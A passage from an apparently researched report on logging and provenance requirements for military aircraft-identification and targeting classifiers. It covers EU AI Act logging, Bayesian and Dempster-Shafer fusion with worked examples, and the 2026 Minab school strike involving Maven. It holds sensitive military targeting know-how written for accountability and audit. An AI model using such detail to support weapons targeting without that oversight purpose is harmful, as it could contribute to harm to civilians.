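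The study takes a useful minimum for an explanation from earlier legal research. An explanation should at least give the factors behind a decision and their relative weight, in terms a person can understand. Lawyers may need the explanation in a different format from operators, so one stored explanation may not serve both.

Operators in the 2018 exercise were also sometimes unsure which of several engagements the weapons-authorisation tool was referring to. Even a log that records the exact time of an approval is useless if nobody can establish which track the operator meant to approve.

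In Allied IMPACT, a human sensor operator watched the video feeds and recognised objects, so the exercise did not test machine-labelled tracks. The assessment was also small, with one full-time post over about three months. It offers practical suggestions for a log, but no evidence that a log built on them would satisfy an inquiry.

The study also raises the problem that allied countries may have different legal duties to keep records. It recommends that partners consider coordinating those duties and decide when one country may see records about another's personnel. Otherwise, the log of a shared track could be complete on two ships but unavailable to investigators from either country.

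### More specific civil rules

Civil law can be more exact. Under Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act (2024), high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. For most of these systems, the article gives purposes for the log, such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. For remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces at a distance, it also gives a minimum list:

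- when each use started and ended
- the reference database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Other articles require providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months. An inspector can check a log for the four items.

The EU AI Act does not apply to systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a company also sells a surveillance system for civil use, the Act can cover that use, and its logging duty applies if that use counts as high-risk.

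The European biometric list would not be enough for air defence anyway, because it requires the input data only for searches that found a match. A log could meet every item on the list and still omit a failed search, such as the one of the airline timetable aboard USS Vincennes.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning offers another model. It is guidance for companies seeking approval for a system, and it separates what a pilot or controller needs during operation from what engineers and investigators need afterwards. Applicants should provide a way to record and retrieve the operational data needed to explain the system's behaviour and its interactions with the user. They should also define when the user will receive an explanation, taking into account how urgent the situation is.

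The agency expects the applicant to choose and justify a time limit, which gives a tester a definite claim to check. It does not set one limit for every cockpit.

### Requirements that a programme can test

The following table lists requirements for a system that labels tracks, derived from these texts. "Text" means that a source contains the requirement or a close equivalent. "Inferred" means that the requirement follows from a text's purpose or from an observed failure.

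| Requirement | A possible test | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An auditor can obtain the design documents, data sources and test results for the version in use | Choose a version in use and request all three | Text, binding: Department of Defense directive |
| Operators can see when a sensor, link or IFF system is degraded | Disable IFF reception in a trial and time the warning | Text, binding, for feedback on system status; inferred for IFF and the time limit |
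| The programme collects data in service and retests safety features after changes | Compare the list of software changes with the test reports | Text, binding, as the testing director directs |
| The programme can list the AI models and datasets that helped to write or test the software | Request the evidence package | Text, binding: instruction reported by MeriTalk |
| Every label leads to one archived software version and its settings | Draw labels at random and retrieve the version for each | Inferred; version tracking is a question in the toolkit |
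| The system stores an explanation with each label | Open entries at random | Text, but only as a toolkit question from Tradewind AI |
| The explanation matches what the classifier computed | Change the evidence it names and see whether the score moves as expected | Inferred |
| The government can read the log without the supplier | Export and open it with no supplier staff present | Inferred from the toolkit's questions on access and formats |
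| Someone who did not write the software can interpret an entry | Give sample entries to a military lawyer | Text, advisory: Gaetjens and colleagues |
| Each approval to engage points to one track | Run several engagements at once and match every approval | Inferred from operators' confusion in the 2018 exercise |
| A label from another unit carries its sender and a reference to the evidence | Send a test label over the data link and ask the sender for the evidence | Inferred |
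| The system writes each entry within a set time and keeps it for a set period | Load the system with its maximum number of tracks, then retrieve entries at the end of the period | Inferred; the six-month minimum in the AI Act is civil |

Most of the requirements that concern a single label are inferred, and the binding requirements mainly concern documents, testing and the state of the equipment. No military text discussed here requires an explanation to be faithful, so an auditor who found a plausible but false reason in a log could object only on the basis of the general demand for transparency.

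### Whether anyone can verify a principle

Critics can fairly object that nobody can verify a principle with no list of fields or time limit. Suppose a programme has excellent records of its training data, a full set of test reports and engineers who can explain how the classifier works, but in operation the system stores only the final label and the time. An auditor could reasonably find that the programme complies with the American traceable principle, even though an investigator could not find out why the system labelled track 04127 hostile, because it discarded the evidence.

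The objection does not apply to every duty. Without a list of fields, an auditor can still check whether test reports exist, whether staff can obtain the design documents and whether the display warns of a failed sensor. General requirements are easier to verify for design and testing than for labelling because they concern a small number of known documents, whereas a classifier may produce thousands of labels in a day.

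The directive instructs the department's research office and its chief AI office to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements". UA.News' *GAO*, a second-hand account of reporting by Defense News, suggests that the supporting work has been slow. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 actions in the department's responsible AI plan were incomplete. A working council on the subject did not meet from the end of 2024 until August 2025, and the responsible AI unit had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026.

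There are also good reasons to leave the details to each programme. A camera network on an aircraft and a radar classifier on a ship use different evidence, and a small interceptor cannot store as much data as a cruiser. A public list of fields could help an enemy work out which signals to fake. Lists also go out of date, and one written before the Vincennes shootdown would probably have included IFF replies but not the position of the range gate.

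According to Just Security, American officials made a similar argument in 2016 about another vague term, the directive's "appropriate levels of human judgment". They said the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. That reasoning also applies to logs, but only until someone has to build one. By then the circumstances are known, and a programme that still has no list of fields or time limits has not decided what its logs require.

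The more convincing arrangement is for policy to fix the questions that people must be able to answer from a log, and for each programme to set its own fields, time limits and retention period before it signs the development contract. Someone outside the programme would then approve those requirements and test against them. This keeps sensitive details out of public documents and lets the requirements for a missile battery differ from those for a ship. It also requires reviewers with enough time and knowledge to reject a weak specification. Officials surveyed by the GAO said better access to such expertise would help them, according to KJZZ.

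## Recording the evidence behind a label

A programme that sets its own log fields can organise them around decisions about labels. Each time software or a person assigns a label, changes it, or checks it and leaves it alone, the system should store a log entry with the decision and its evidence. Checks that change nothing need entries too, because a wrong label that passed five checks points to a different fault from one that nobody examined.

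### The fields of an entry

Suppose a ship's software changes the type of track 04127 from undetermined to fighter. The values below are invented.

| Field | Example | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Time of the event, with the clock's estimated error | 14:32:07.418 UTC, ± 5 ms | Evidence that arrived after the decision but seems to support it |
| Track number, plus an internal identifier that the system never reuses | 04127; object 88213 | A number that has passed to another aircraft |
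| Earlier numbers, with dates and times | 03655 until 14:20:11 | Evidence left under a dropped number |
| Old and new label, with identity and type separate | Type: undetermined to fighter. Identity: unknown, unchanged | A new type that people mistake for a new identity |
| Full score distribution | Fighter 0.48, airliner 0.44, helicopter 0.05, other 0.03 | A near tie that the display showed as a firm answer |
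| Input values, or a pointer to a stored copy | Speed 231 m/s, height 3,100 m, camera image 5521 | Evidence that belongs to another object |
| Source and age of each input | Own radar, 0.4 s; own camera, 41 s | Old data that looked current |
| Sensor health and viewing conditions | Camera working, haze; IFF interrogator passed its test at 14:05 | A fault in the equipment that looks like behaviour of the aircraft |
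| Model version | Image network 4.2.1 | An update that changed how the classifier behaves |
| Settings in force | "Tension" loss table, force mix 12 | A label that changed although no new evidence arrived |
| Threshold or rule | Highest score wins if above 0.45 | A threshold set too low |
| Person or process responsible | Fusion software; operator 3 accepted | An operator's judgement that people later credit to the classifier, or the reverse |

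If the entry kept only the winning score, an investigator would see "fighter 0.48" and could not tell that "airliner" had scored within 0.04 of it. A slightly different camera angle might have reversed the result.

The scores are only the classifier's own estimates. Military Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting system that reported 90% confidence in 2021 but was right about 25% of the time in real conditions. A single entry can't reveal an error like that, but engineers can find it by collecting all the labels with scores near 0.9 and checking whether about nine in ten proved correct. To make this possible, each entry needs another field, empty at first, where someone can later record what the object was and how they know.

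Viewing conditions can also change how reliable a score is. Military Times cites Pentagon figures, published by Bloomberg in 2024, on the Maven Smart System, which the US military uses to combine intelligence and manage targets. Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility. A single average across clear and hazy days would understate accuracy on clear days and overstate it on hazy ones.

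Missing evidence is easy to record badly. The entry should have separate codes for no interrogation, no answer and a known equipment fault, such as the one on Gettysburg, instead of a single "no IFF reply". It should also list sources that somebody searched without finding anything, such as the airline timetable on Vincennes.

A pointer saves space when many entries use the same image, but it works only while the image exists. Software that deletes old files must therefore first check that no entry still points to them.

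### Provenance as a graph

An entry describes one event, but the evidence behind it has a longer history. Provenance is the recorded origin and processing history of a piece of data. Engineers often store it as a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. In 2013, the World Wide Web Consortium published PROV, a standard vocabulary for describing provenance. In a PROV graph, the nodes are entities (pieces of data), activities (processes that use or produce data) and agents (the people, organisations or software responsible).

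The arrows run from a result back to its sources. For track 04127, an investigator could follow them like this:

1. The label "fighter" leads to the fusion run that produced it and the operator who accepted it.
2. The fusion run leads to the settings in force, the track's state at that moment and the network's scores.
3. The scores lead to camera image 5521 and version 4.2.1 of the network.
4. The track's state leads to the radar detections that the tracker joined together.
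5. A separate node records the decision to associate the image with this track, including any other track that the software considered.

The system has to create a new node whenever something changes. If it overwrote the track's state every second, the arrow from an old label would point to data that did not exist when the software assigned the label.

Engineers can also follow the arrows forwards. If they discover that a camera was misaligned between 14:00 and 15:00, they can start from the images it took in that hour and list every label based on any of them, including labels that nobody has questioned.

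A graph can also show whether two pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose a ship's software rates an aircraft as equally likely to be a friend or an enemy, and then receives a sensor report that is four times as likely if the aircraft is an enemy. The odds of an enemy become 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The ship sends this conclusion to another unit, which relays it back under its own name. If the software counts the relayed report as new evidence, the odds become 4 × 4 = 16 to 1 and the probability rises to 94%, although nobody has made a second observation. The graph would show that both reports come from the same detection.

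If the graph had a node for every detection, one radar detection per second on each of 500 tracks would add 43.2 million nodes a day. Designers can instead create one node for all the detections between two log entries, with a pointer to the radar file. This keeps the graph small, but anyone who wants to examine a single detection has to open the file.

### Merged, split and renumbered tracks

Because the internal identifier always stays with the same object, the system can treat the track number as a property that the object holds between a start time and an end time. Any search by track number has to include a time, because a number can pass to another aircraft within minutes, as 4474 did near the USS Vincennes.

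Each kind of change needs its own treatment:

- When software merges two tracks, the new track gets arrows to both of the old ones. If their labels differed, the entry records which label survived and why.
- When one track splits into two, each new track leads back to the shared past. The software marks both labels as inherited, because the evidence may have come from only one of the aircraft.
- When only the number changes, the object keeps its identifier and its evidence, and the system records when each number applied.
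- When an operator finds that two crossing tracks have swapped aircraft, he or she adds a correction that gives the time of the swap. The old entries stay as they were, since they show what the crew believed.

### What other units send

When a label arrives over a data link, the receiving ship's graph goes back no further than the sender. The ship should store the complete message, the sender, the sender's track number and the time of arrival. It should also store its decision to match the message to one of its own tracks, along with the distance between the two tracks' positions. An investigator can then ask the sender for the evidence behind that track number at that time.

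Existing formats carry part of what the log needs:

| Format | Useful contents | What a programme has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Link 16 | Track number, identity, type and track quality; messages that resolve duplicates or link related tracks | Score distribution, inputs and their ages, model version, settings, thresholds |
| ASTERIX category 062, the European format for air-traffic tracks | Time to 1/128 of a second, and the age of the last update from each kind of sensor | Military identity beyond IFF results, classifier scores, model version |
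| STANAG 4676, NATO's format for surveillance tracks | Lasting track identifiers, detections, relations between tracks, the credibility of a classification | Loss tables and thresholds |

ASTERIX is a good model for recording IFF results. Its field for Mode 4, an older secure military mode, has separate codes for no interrogation, a friendly reply, an unknown reply and no reply.

Link 16 has too little capacity to send the evidence itself, but a short reference to it is practical. At 840 bits a time slot, one 50 kB snapshot (400,000 bits) would fill 477 slots, or 3.7 seconds of the network's time. If the partners cannot agree on a field for the reference, the sender, track number and time can identify the evidence instead, provided that the partners' clocks are synchronised.

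### Clocks that disagree

An aircraft at 250 m/s covers 125 m in half a second. If a camera's clock and the radar's differ by 0.5 s, software that compares their data will misplace the aircraft by that distance, which may be enough to attach the image to the wrong aircraft in a formation. For a missile at 1,000 m/s, the error would be 500 m. To keep the error below 10 m at 250 m/s, the clocks have to agree to within 40 milliseconds.

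Without correction, a quartz clock with an error of ten parts per million gains or loses 0.86 s a day. The log should therefore record when each clock last synchronised with a reference such as GPS, and how large the correction was. Numbering the entries preserves their order if a correction sets the clock back. The log should also state the time scale, because GPS time has been 18 seconds ahead of UTC since 2017, and confusing the two would misplace an aircraft flying at 250 m/s by 4.5 km.

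Each input needs both a measurement time and an arrival time. Image 5521 was 41 seconds old when the fusion software used it. If the system had recorded only the arrival time, the image would have looked current.

Investigators can sometimes work out an unknown clock error from the tracks by comparing two sensors' positions for aircraft that flew through the same area in opposite directions. A clock error shifts each position along the direction of flight, so one sensor places eastbound aircraft too far east and westbound aircraft too far west. A misaligned sensor shifts both the same way. Dividing the shift by the aircraft's speed gives the clock error, so a shift of 125 m at 250 m/s means an error of 0.5 s. This method works only if the error stayed constant, and it cannot correct the time of a voice report or a button press.

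### How much to store

Suppose a system follows 500 tracks and writes a 2 kB entry for each one every second. It would write 500 × 2 kB × 86,400, or 86.4 GB a day. If it instead saved a 50 kB snapshot of the evidence only when a label changed, 10,000 changes an hour would produce 10,000 × 24 × 50 kB, or 12 GB a day.

The entries written every second show how a score moved before the label changed, and they also cover tracks whose labels never changed. But 2 kB can hold only numbers and pointers, not an image or a raw radar return. A label that changes and changes back within a second may also go unrecorded.

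A snapshot can include a cropped image or a short piece of signal, which may be enough to run the classifier again. But the system stores nothing between changes, so nobody could see afterwards that the score for "airliner" had been rising for ten minutes, or that the threshold had prevented a correction.

Using both methods takes 98.4 GB a day, or just under 3 TB in 30 days, which fits on one commercial drive. A ship or ground station therefore has little reason to drop either method to save space. An aircraft with less storage could cut the regular entry to 200 bytes, enough for the position, the two highest scores and the sensors' status. Those entries would take 8.64 GB a day, or about 20.6 GB with the snapshots.

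The estimate for snapshots depends on how stable the labels are. A track whose score hovers around a threshold could change label every second, or 3,600 times an hour, so three such tracks would exceed the allowance of 10,000. The system also needs capacity for peaks. If the alert state rises and the software relabels all 500 tracks at once, the system has to write 25 MB of snapshots when it is already busy.

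A system that saves snapshots of the evidence only when a label changes will miss cases where a label is wrong because nobody changed it. It should also save a snapshot when a person reviews a label and keeps it, when strong evidence contradicts the label, and when somebody dismisses a warning.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, reports that at least 157 people were killed, most of them children. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. The school was a fixed site, not a track, and its label had been in a database for years. The case is still relevant because some people had evidence against the label, but that evidence never reached those who used the label.

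The Pentagon investigated the Iran school strike but had not released its report as of October. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* said that officials intended to wait until after the elections at the earliest. Much of the public account comes from anonymous officials who spoke to Bloomberg, and several outlets carried or summarised its reporting, so agreement between their articles is not independent confirmation.

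By 2017, almost a decade before the strike, walls and separate entrances divided the school from a Revolutionary Guard compound, and a 2018 satellite image shows painted walls and play markings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and entered a remark in a digital tool that had no link to MIDB, the 1980s database that is the authoritative source for US targeting. Analysts reviewed the building several more times, but nobody updated the database, according to Bloomberg's reporting in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

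In a provenance graph, the 2019 remark would have been a node with no arrow joining it to the label, so an officer tracing the label's sources would never have reached it. A search by location could have found it, but only if the search covered both systems. A programme therefore needs a way to search for evidence that no one has linked to a label, as well as a provenance graph.

The later reviews may have made the label look better supported than it was. The New Indian Express, summarising Bloomberg's reporting, says confidence in the military classification stayed high throughout the process. If each reviewer relied on the old record, all their approvals depended on one source.

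Recording the age of the evidence would not have been enough either. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relays a CNN report that the Pentagon's target-development platform already had alerts about records that needed checking. Commanders set them aside, and two sources in a CNN article carried by KEYT said they did so for "expediency". A useful log would show which alerts appeared for this site, who dismissed them and the reason they gave. It would also show whether Central Command, which ran the operation, carried out an optional check of the intelligence behind its targets. This remains unclear, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

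Accounts of AI's role conflict. The site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when Central Command entered it into Maven, and it emerged as a recommended target for the first day. Palantir's Maven combines more than 150 data inputs and cut work on target lists from hours to minutes. In the Bloomberg article carried by the Los Angeles Times, officials involved in the Pentagon investigation said that some staff relied on Maven too much and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence that its software was to blame.

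In March, former military officials and others familiar with the campaign instead emphasised mistakes by human analysts, who they believed had missed the changes or failed to record them (Albergotti, 2026, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). The site had probably been on a target list for years, and at the time the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. They thought that software that compares satellite images, or even an internet search, could have prevented the strike.

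Outlets also disagree about Claude, the Anthropic language model inside Maven. Military Times says it ranked targets by importance and drafted legal justifications, while Albergotti says it scanned and summarised documents. Neither account shows what Claude did with the record for Minab.

The available evidence suggests that the wrong label came from records maintained by people, and it does not show that an AI system chose the school independently. The officials' account makes it plausible that Maven's recommendation discouraged people from checking the label, but outsiders cannot test this without the investigation's report. Maven's records could help if they show how it ranked the site, the age it displayed for the evidence, and whether anyone opened the underlying file before approving the strike.

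Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already caught some anomalies. The function can check only sources it can access. In Bloomberg's June article, people familiar with the intelligence platforms said that the gap between imagery remarks and the official target database was still causing problems. The Los Angeles Times carried both articles.

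## Reasoning that can be logged directly

Some classifiers reach a label through steps that a person can read, such as "no IFF reply" or "outside the airway". Software can copy those steps into the log entry as a faithful explanation. Fixed rules, decision trees, Bayesian probability and belief functions all work this way, but they treat doubtful or contradictory evidence very differently.

### Rules and decision trees

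A fixed rule is the easiest kind of reasoning to log. A log entry explaining a label from the Aegis rule for very high tracks needs only the rule's name and limits, the measured height and speed, and their likely errors. For example, if the speed was 1,160 knots with an error of 30 knots, and the rule's lower limit was 1,150 knots, an investigator can see that the rule barely applied.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer determines the next question. Software usually builds the tree from labelled examples, choosing the questions and thresholds that best separate the classes. The explanation for one track is its path through the tree, such as "slower than 250 m/s, above 3,000 m, turning slowly: airliner". The choice of 250 m/s rather than 280 depends on the training examples, which the path does not show, so the log should identify them too. Engineers often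 average hundreds of trees to improve accuracy, but each label then has hundreds of paths, too many for a person to read.

A readable reason can still be a bad one. On the Vincennes, "originated in Iran" was a complete and faithful explanation of the label "unknown assumed enemy". The reason came from a written instruction, so someone could at least find and correct it.

The Naval Postgraduate School has built a prototype that combines rules with reinforcement learning. It grew out of a thesis by Mooren (2017), *Reinforcement learning applications to combat identification*, and uses Soar, an open-source rule-based system from the University of Michigan. The rules propose labels, and the learning adjusts how strongly the software prefers each rule, based on feedback on earlier results.

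In *Design, Demonstration, and Proof of Concept Using the Explainable Reinforcement Learning (XAI)*, Zhao, Kendall and Schwamm (2021) tested the prototype on tracks that Aegis ships had recorded during RIMPAC 2020, a multinational exercise near Hawaii. The software calculated 15 features of each track's motion, such as average speed and total change of heading. It then showed alerts for unusual tracks on a tactical display. Each alert included a confidence value and a reason, for example that the object was flying low and slowly.

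Zhao and colleagues concluded that the method could feasibly separate military aircraft from others, but they gave no error rate. Many of the features are averages over the whole track, so a sudden turn towards the ship after twenty minutes of level flight would barely change them. The display shows the rule behind a decision but not the training that made the software prefer that rule, so the log also needs a copy of the preferences in force. In an earlier paper, *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Large-Scale Cognitive Reasoning*, Zhao, Mooren and Derbinsky gave their opinion that the method could scale up to large rule bases, but said future work would have to prove it.

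### Adding up uncertain evidence

Most evidence about an aircraft only makes one identity more likely than another. A Bayesian calculation starts with the prior odds, which are the odds that the aircraft is hostile rather than friendly before any evidence about this particular aircraft, and multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the aircraft is hostile, divided by the probability of seeing it if the aircraft is friendly.

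In this example, with invented numbers, an aircraft approaches a ship along the route that friendly jets use to return. Planners expect one hostile aircraft for every four friendly ones, so the prior odds that it is hostile are 0.25. The aircraft does not answer IFF, and its speed and height fit an attack somewhat better than a return.

| Item | Probability if hostile | Probability if friendly | Ratio | Log-ratio (base 2) | Log-ratio with a faulty interrogator |
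|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior odds | | | 0.25 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| No IFF reply | 0.98 | 0.05 | 19.6 | +4.29 | +0.71 |
| Motion | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| On the return route | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.2 | −2.32 | −2.32 |
| Result | | | 1.96 | +0.97 | −2.61 |

The odds become 0.25 × 19.6 × 2 × 0.2 = 1.96, which is a 66% probability (1.96 / 2.96) that the aircraft is hostile. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each item's log-ratio is its contribution to the total. In base 2, each unit doubles the odds. The missing reply raised the odds by more than four doublings, and without it the aircraft would look friendly.

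If the crew knows that the interrogator is faulty and that a friendly aircraft will fail to reply 60% of the time, the ratio for silence falls to 0.98 / 0.60 = 1.63. The odds drop to 0.163 and the probability that the aircraft is hostile drops to 14%, even though the aircraft's behaviour is the same.

An entry that reads "no IFF reply, 66% hostile" would hide this dependence. The log has to store the assumed probabilities, 0.98 and 0.05, and where they came from. An engineer who later learns of the fault can then replace the 0.05 and repeat the calculation, or work out how wrong an assumption would have to be to change the label. Here the aircraft is more likely friendly than hostile if friends fail to reply more than 9.8% of the time, so the label depends on someone's estimate that the true figure is about 5%.

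In *Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration*, Ralston (1999) proposed taking such figures from exercises, tests or analysis. He expected them to vary with the forces, their training and the theatre. He gave each source a table with a row for every possible output, including "no reply" and "cannot identify", because even a null result may be informative.

He also explained why a verbal rule can be worse than a calculation, using an example with four sources: IFF, a visual observer, non-cooperative recognition and a command network. IFF has two possible outputs and the others have three each, which makes 54 combinations. A typical verbal rule would allow an engagement only if the observer or the recognition system indicated hostile, and neither IFF nor the network indicated friend.

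With Ralston's invented figures, that rule would allow an engagement when IFF was silent, the observer reported hostile, the recognition system indicated friend and the network was undecided, a combination with a likelihood ratio of 8.4. It would forbid an engagement when IFF was silent, the network indicated hostile and the observer and recognition system were undecided, although the evidence is stronger, with a ratio of 9.8.

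His remedy is to rank all 54 combinations by likelihood ratio and declare a track "hostile" if its combination ranks at or above a chosen cut-off. About 10¹⁶ rules are possible for these four sources, but only 55 follow the ranking. The log then needs to record the combination, its ratio and the cut-off, and commanders can openly debate the cut-off as a trade-off between missing enemies and firing on friends.

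### NATO's combining process

Bodenmüller's Airbus system is based on NATO's standard identification data combining process, set out in STANAG 4162. The process performs this calculation with more classes and keeps most of the numbers in tables. Stroscher and Schneider's *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* describes a prototype that ran on simulated and live data in a German air-defence control centre.

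Each source has two tables. The source probability matrix gives the probability of each output for each property that the source can detect, such as a working transponder. The mapping matrix gives the probability that an object of each class has that property. The software combines them as

P(D | B) = Σ P(D | Oₖ) × P(Oₖ | B)

where D is the source's output, Oₖ are the properties and B is the class.

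The 0.05 in the example above could come from two such tables. Suppose the interrogator misses 2% of working transponders and never gets a reply from an aircraft without one, and 97% of friendly aircraft have a working transponder. The probability of silence from a friend is then 0.97 × 0.02 + 0.03 × 1, or about 0.05. If 2% of enemy aircraft can send a valid reply, the probability of silence from an enemy is 0.02 × 0.02 + 0.98 × 1, or about 0.98.

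Separate tables help engineers find the assumption that failed. If the interrogator starts missing 59% of working transponders, the figure for a friend rises to 0.60 and the figure for an enemy only to 0.99, which still gives a 14% probability that the track is hostile. This fault changes only the sensor's table. If friendly squadrons instead flew with their transponders switched off, the error would be in the mapping matrix.

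Bodenmüller also provides alternative tables for conditions such as a jammed radar. The log entry should record who or what selected the table. The watch on Gettysburg did not know about the IFF fault, so software that relied on the watch to choose a "faulty interrogator" table would have kept using the normal one.

Once the software has combined the sources and applied the force mix as the prior, the expected loss for each label is

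Risk(label) = Σ P(class) × loss(label, class)

and the software proposes the label with the lowest risk. Suppose that in peacetime the label "hostile" costs 100 if the aircraft is friendly and nothing if it is an enemy. "Suspect" costs 20 for a friend and 10 for an enemy, and "assumed friend" costs nothing for a friend and 60 for an enemy. In a period of tension, planners raise the cost of underrating an enemy to 60 for "suspect" and 200 for "assumed friend". These losses are also invented.

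| Proposed label | Peace, 66% hostile | Tension, 66% hostile | Peace, 14% hostile | Tension, 14% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 33.8 | **33.8** | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Suspect | **13.4** | 46.5 | 18.6 | **25.6** |
| Assumed friend | 39.7 | 132.4 | **8.4** | 28.1 |

The lowest risk in each column is in bold. At 66%, changing the loss table changes the label from "suspect" to "hostile" with no new evidence. In tension at 14%, the risks of the best two labels differ by only 2.5, so a small change in the losses a planner assigns would reverse their order. A log that stores the risk of every label, not just the chosen one, shows how close the choice was.

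Bodenmüller's system compares the sources in pairs and also compares the combined evidence with the expected force mix. The second comparison could flag an airliner where planners expected only military aircraft. Without that check, a strong prior might outweigh good evidence.

Stroscher and Schneider studied whether imprecise table values would spoil the results and found the results "satisfactory" for known sensors. They reported that inconsistent sources could cause difficulty but that the process detected those cases reliably. They gave no figures, and their finding concerns slightly inaccurate values, whereas an unnoticed fault can make a value twelve times too small, as in the example. They also warned that live data differs from what specifications suggest, so engineers can tune the process only through intensive testing.

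There is little outside evidence of accuracy. Bodenmüller could not publish results for security reasons and wrote only that the identifications met military operators' expectations. Meeting those expectations is a weak test, because operators can share a wrong expectation, as the crew of the Vincennes did.

### When sources contradict each other

Belief functions, also called Dempster-Shafer theory, let a source leave part of its belief uncommitted. A sensor with no information about an aircraft can assign all its belief to "hostile or friend" instead of reporting 50% for each.

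Take a motion classifier that gives 0.8 to hostile and leaves 0.2 uncommitted, and a data-link report that gives 0.7 to friend and leaves 0.3 uncommitted. To combine them, the software multiplies every part of one by every part of the other:

| | Friend 0.7 | Uncommitted 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **Hostile 0.8** | 0.56 in conflict | 0.24 hostile |
| **Uncommitted 0.2** | 0.14 friend | 0.06 uncommitted |

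An aircraft cannot be both hostile and friendly, so 0.56 of the belief supports an impossible combination. The methods differ in what they do with it:

| Method | Hostile | Friend | Uncommitted | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.14 | Removed |
| Yager's rule | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.62 | Added to uncommitted |
| Transferable belief model | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.56, kept separate |

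Dempster's rule discards the conflict and divides the remaining values by 0.44 so that they again add up to 1 (apart from rounding). This step, called normalisation, hides the disagreement. A single uncontradicted sensor that reported 0.55 hostile, 0.32 friend and 0.14 uncommitted would produce the same result. An operator might reasonably accept one case and question the other, but could tell them apart only if the software displayed the conflict value of 0.56.

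Yager's rule is more cautious because it treats the conflict as ignorance. However, two sensors that had barely observed the aircraft could also leave 0.62 uncommitted. Those sensors would need to observe it again, whereas if two sensors contradict each other, someone has to find out which is wrong. The log should therefore record the conflict value whichever rule the designer chooses.

*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (Farrell, 2022) recommends keeping the conflict as a separate quantity. Farrell illustrates the danger of normalisation with a well-known medical example. One doctor thinks a patient has a migraine (99%) or a stroke (1%), and another thinks it is allergies (99%) or a stroke (1%). Dempster's rule and a Bayesian calculation both make a stroke certain, since it is the only diagnosis neither doctor ruled out. The transferable belief model assigns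 99.99% of the belief to conflict, which Farrell interprets as a sign that the patient has something else.

The example depends on each doctor giving the other's diagnosis a probability of zero. If each gave it 1% and his own diagnosis 98%, the same multiplication would put a stroke at about 0.5%, with the rest split evenly between migraine and allergies. So a designer can avoid the worst of this problem by never entering a probability of exactly zero in a table. In air defence, high conflict may mean that a sensor is faulty or that one of the reports concerns a different aircraft, rather than that the object belongs to a class nobody listed.

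When a report may belong to another track, Farrell uses a separate method that assumes only that at least one source is right. For the two reports above, this method leaves all the belief uncommitted. The record therefore shows either 0.55 hostile or no committed belief, depending on an earlier judgement about association, and the entry has to include that judgement.

He also considers what happens when an enemy and a civilian aircraft cross and the tracker can no longer tell which is which. His method gives both tracks the same mixed estimate. If later evidence shows that one is the civilian, the software deduces that the other is the enemy. This can save time, but the new "enemy" label isn't based on a new observation of that aircraft. Its log entry needs a link to the evidence on the other track, because an error there would make both labels wrong.

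Even with the transferable belief model, the conflict can disappear from the result when the software makes a decision. The software splits the uncommitted belief equally between the classes, then divides by the total belief not in conflict. In this example, that gives (0.24 + 0.03) / 0.44, or 61% hostile, the same as this step would give after Dempster's rule. If the system logs only the final percentage, the log doesn't show the conflict under either method.

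### A classifier from 2026

*An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (Bhutia, Kumaraguru and Muniraj, July 2026) applies belief functions to targets observed from a fighter aircraft. Its classifier distinguishes eight types of object, including bombers, airliners, helicopters and air-to-air missiles. It uses two kinds of neural network and a support vector machine, another learned classifier, to examine motion and radar cross-section one second at a time.

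The software first reduces each classifier's scores according to that classifier's past accuracy. If a classifier was right 81% of the time, the software always leaves 0.19 of the belief uncommitted. It then moves some belief to pairs that are easy to confuse, such as bomber and airliner. If that classifier scored bomber at 0.60 and airliner at 0.30, the log entry would show 0.16 for bomber, 0.08 for airliner and 0.49 for "bomber or airliner". The pair has the most support, so a pilot can see that the type is still undecided.

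Bhutia and colleagues report 88% accuracy in identifying aircraft type, compared with 81% for the best single classifier and 85% for Dempster's rule applied to all three over time. The number of one-second segments in which the software misclassified a bomber fell from 475 with Dempster's rule to 251. However, they count a prediction as correct if the best-supported class or pair of classes contains the true type, so "bomber or airliner" is correct for an airliner. Part of the improvement may therefore come from giving broader answers rather than recognising more aircraft, though broader answers may be right in combat.

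The software labels each aircraft's intent as hostile, non-hostile or suspicious, with 93% accuracy. A plain decision tree using the same inputs also reached 93%, so the belief functions did not improve accuracy here, although they gave higher confidence in correct answers. Dempster's rule reduced accuracy to 85% because it kept combining old evidence after an aircraft had changed its behaviour. The new method discards the earlier evidence when it differs too much from the latest, and a log should record each time this happens.

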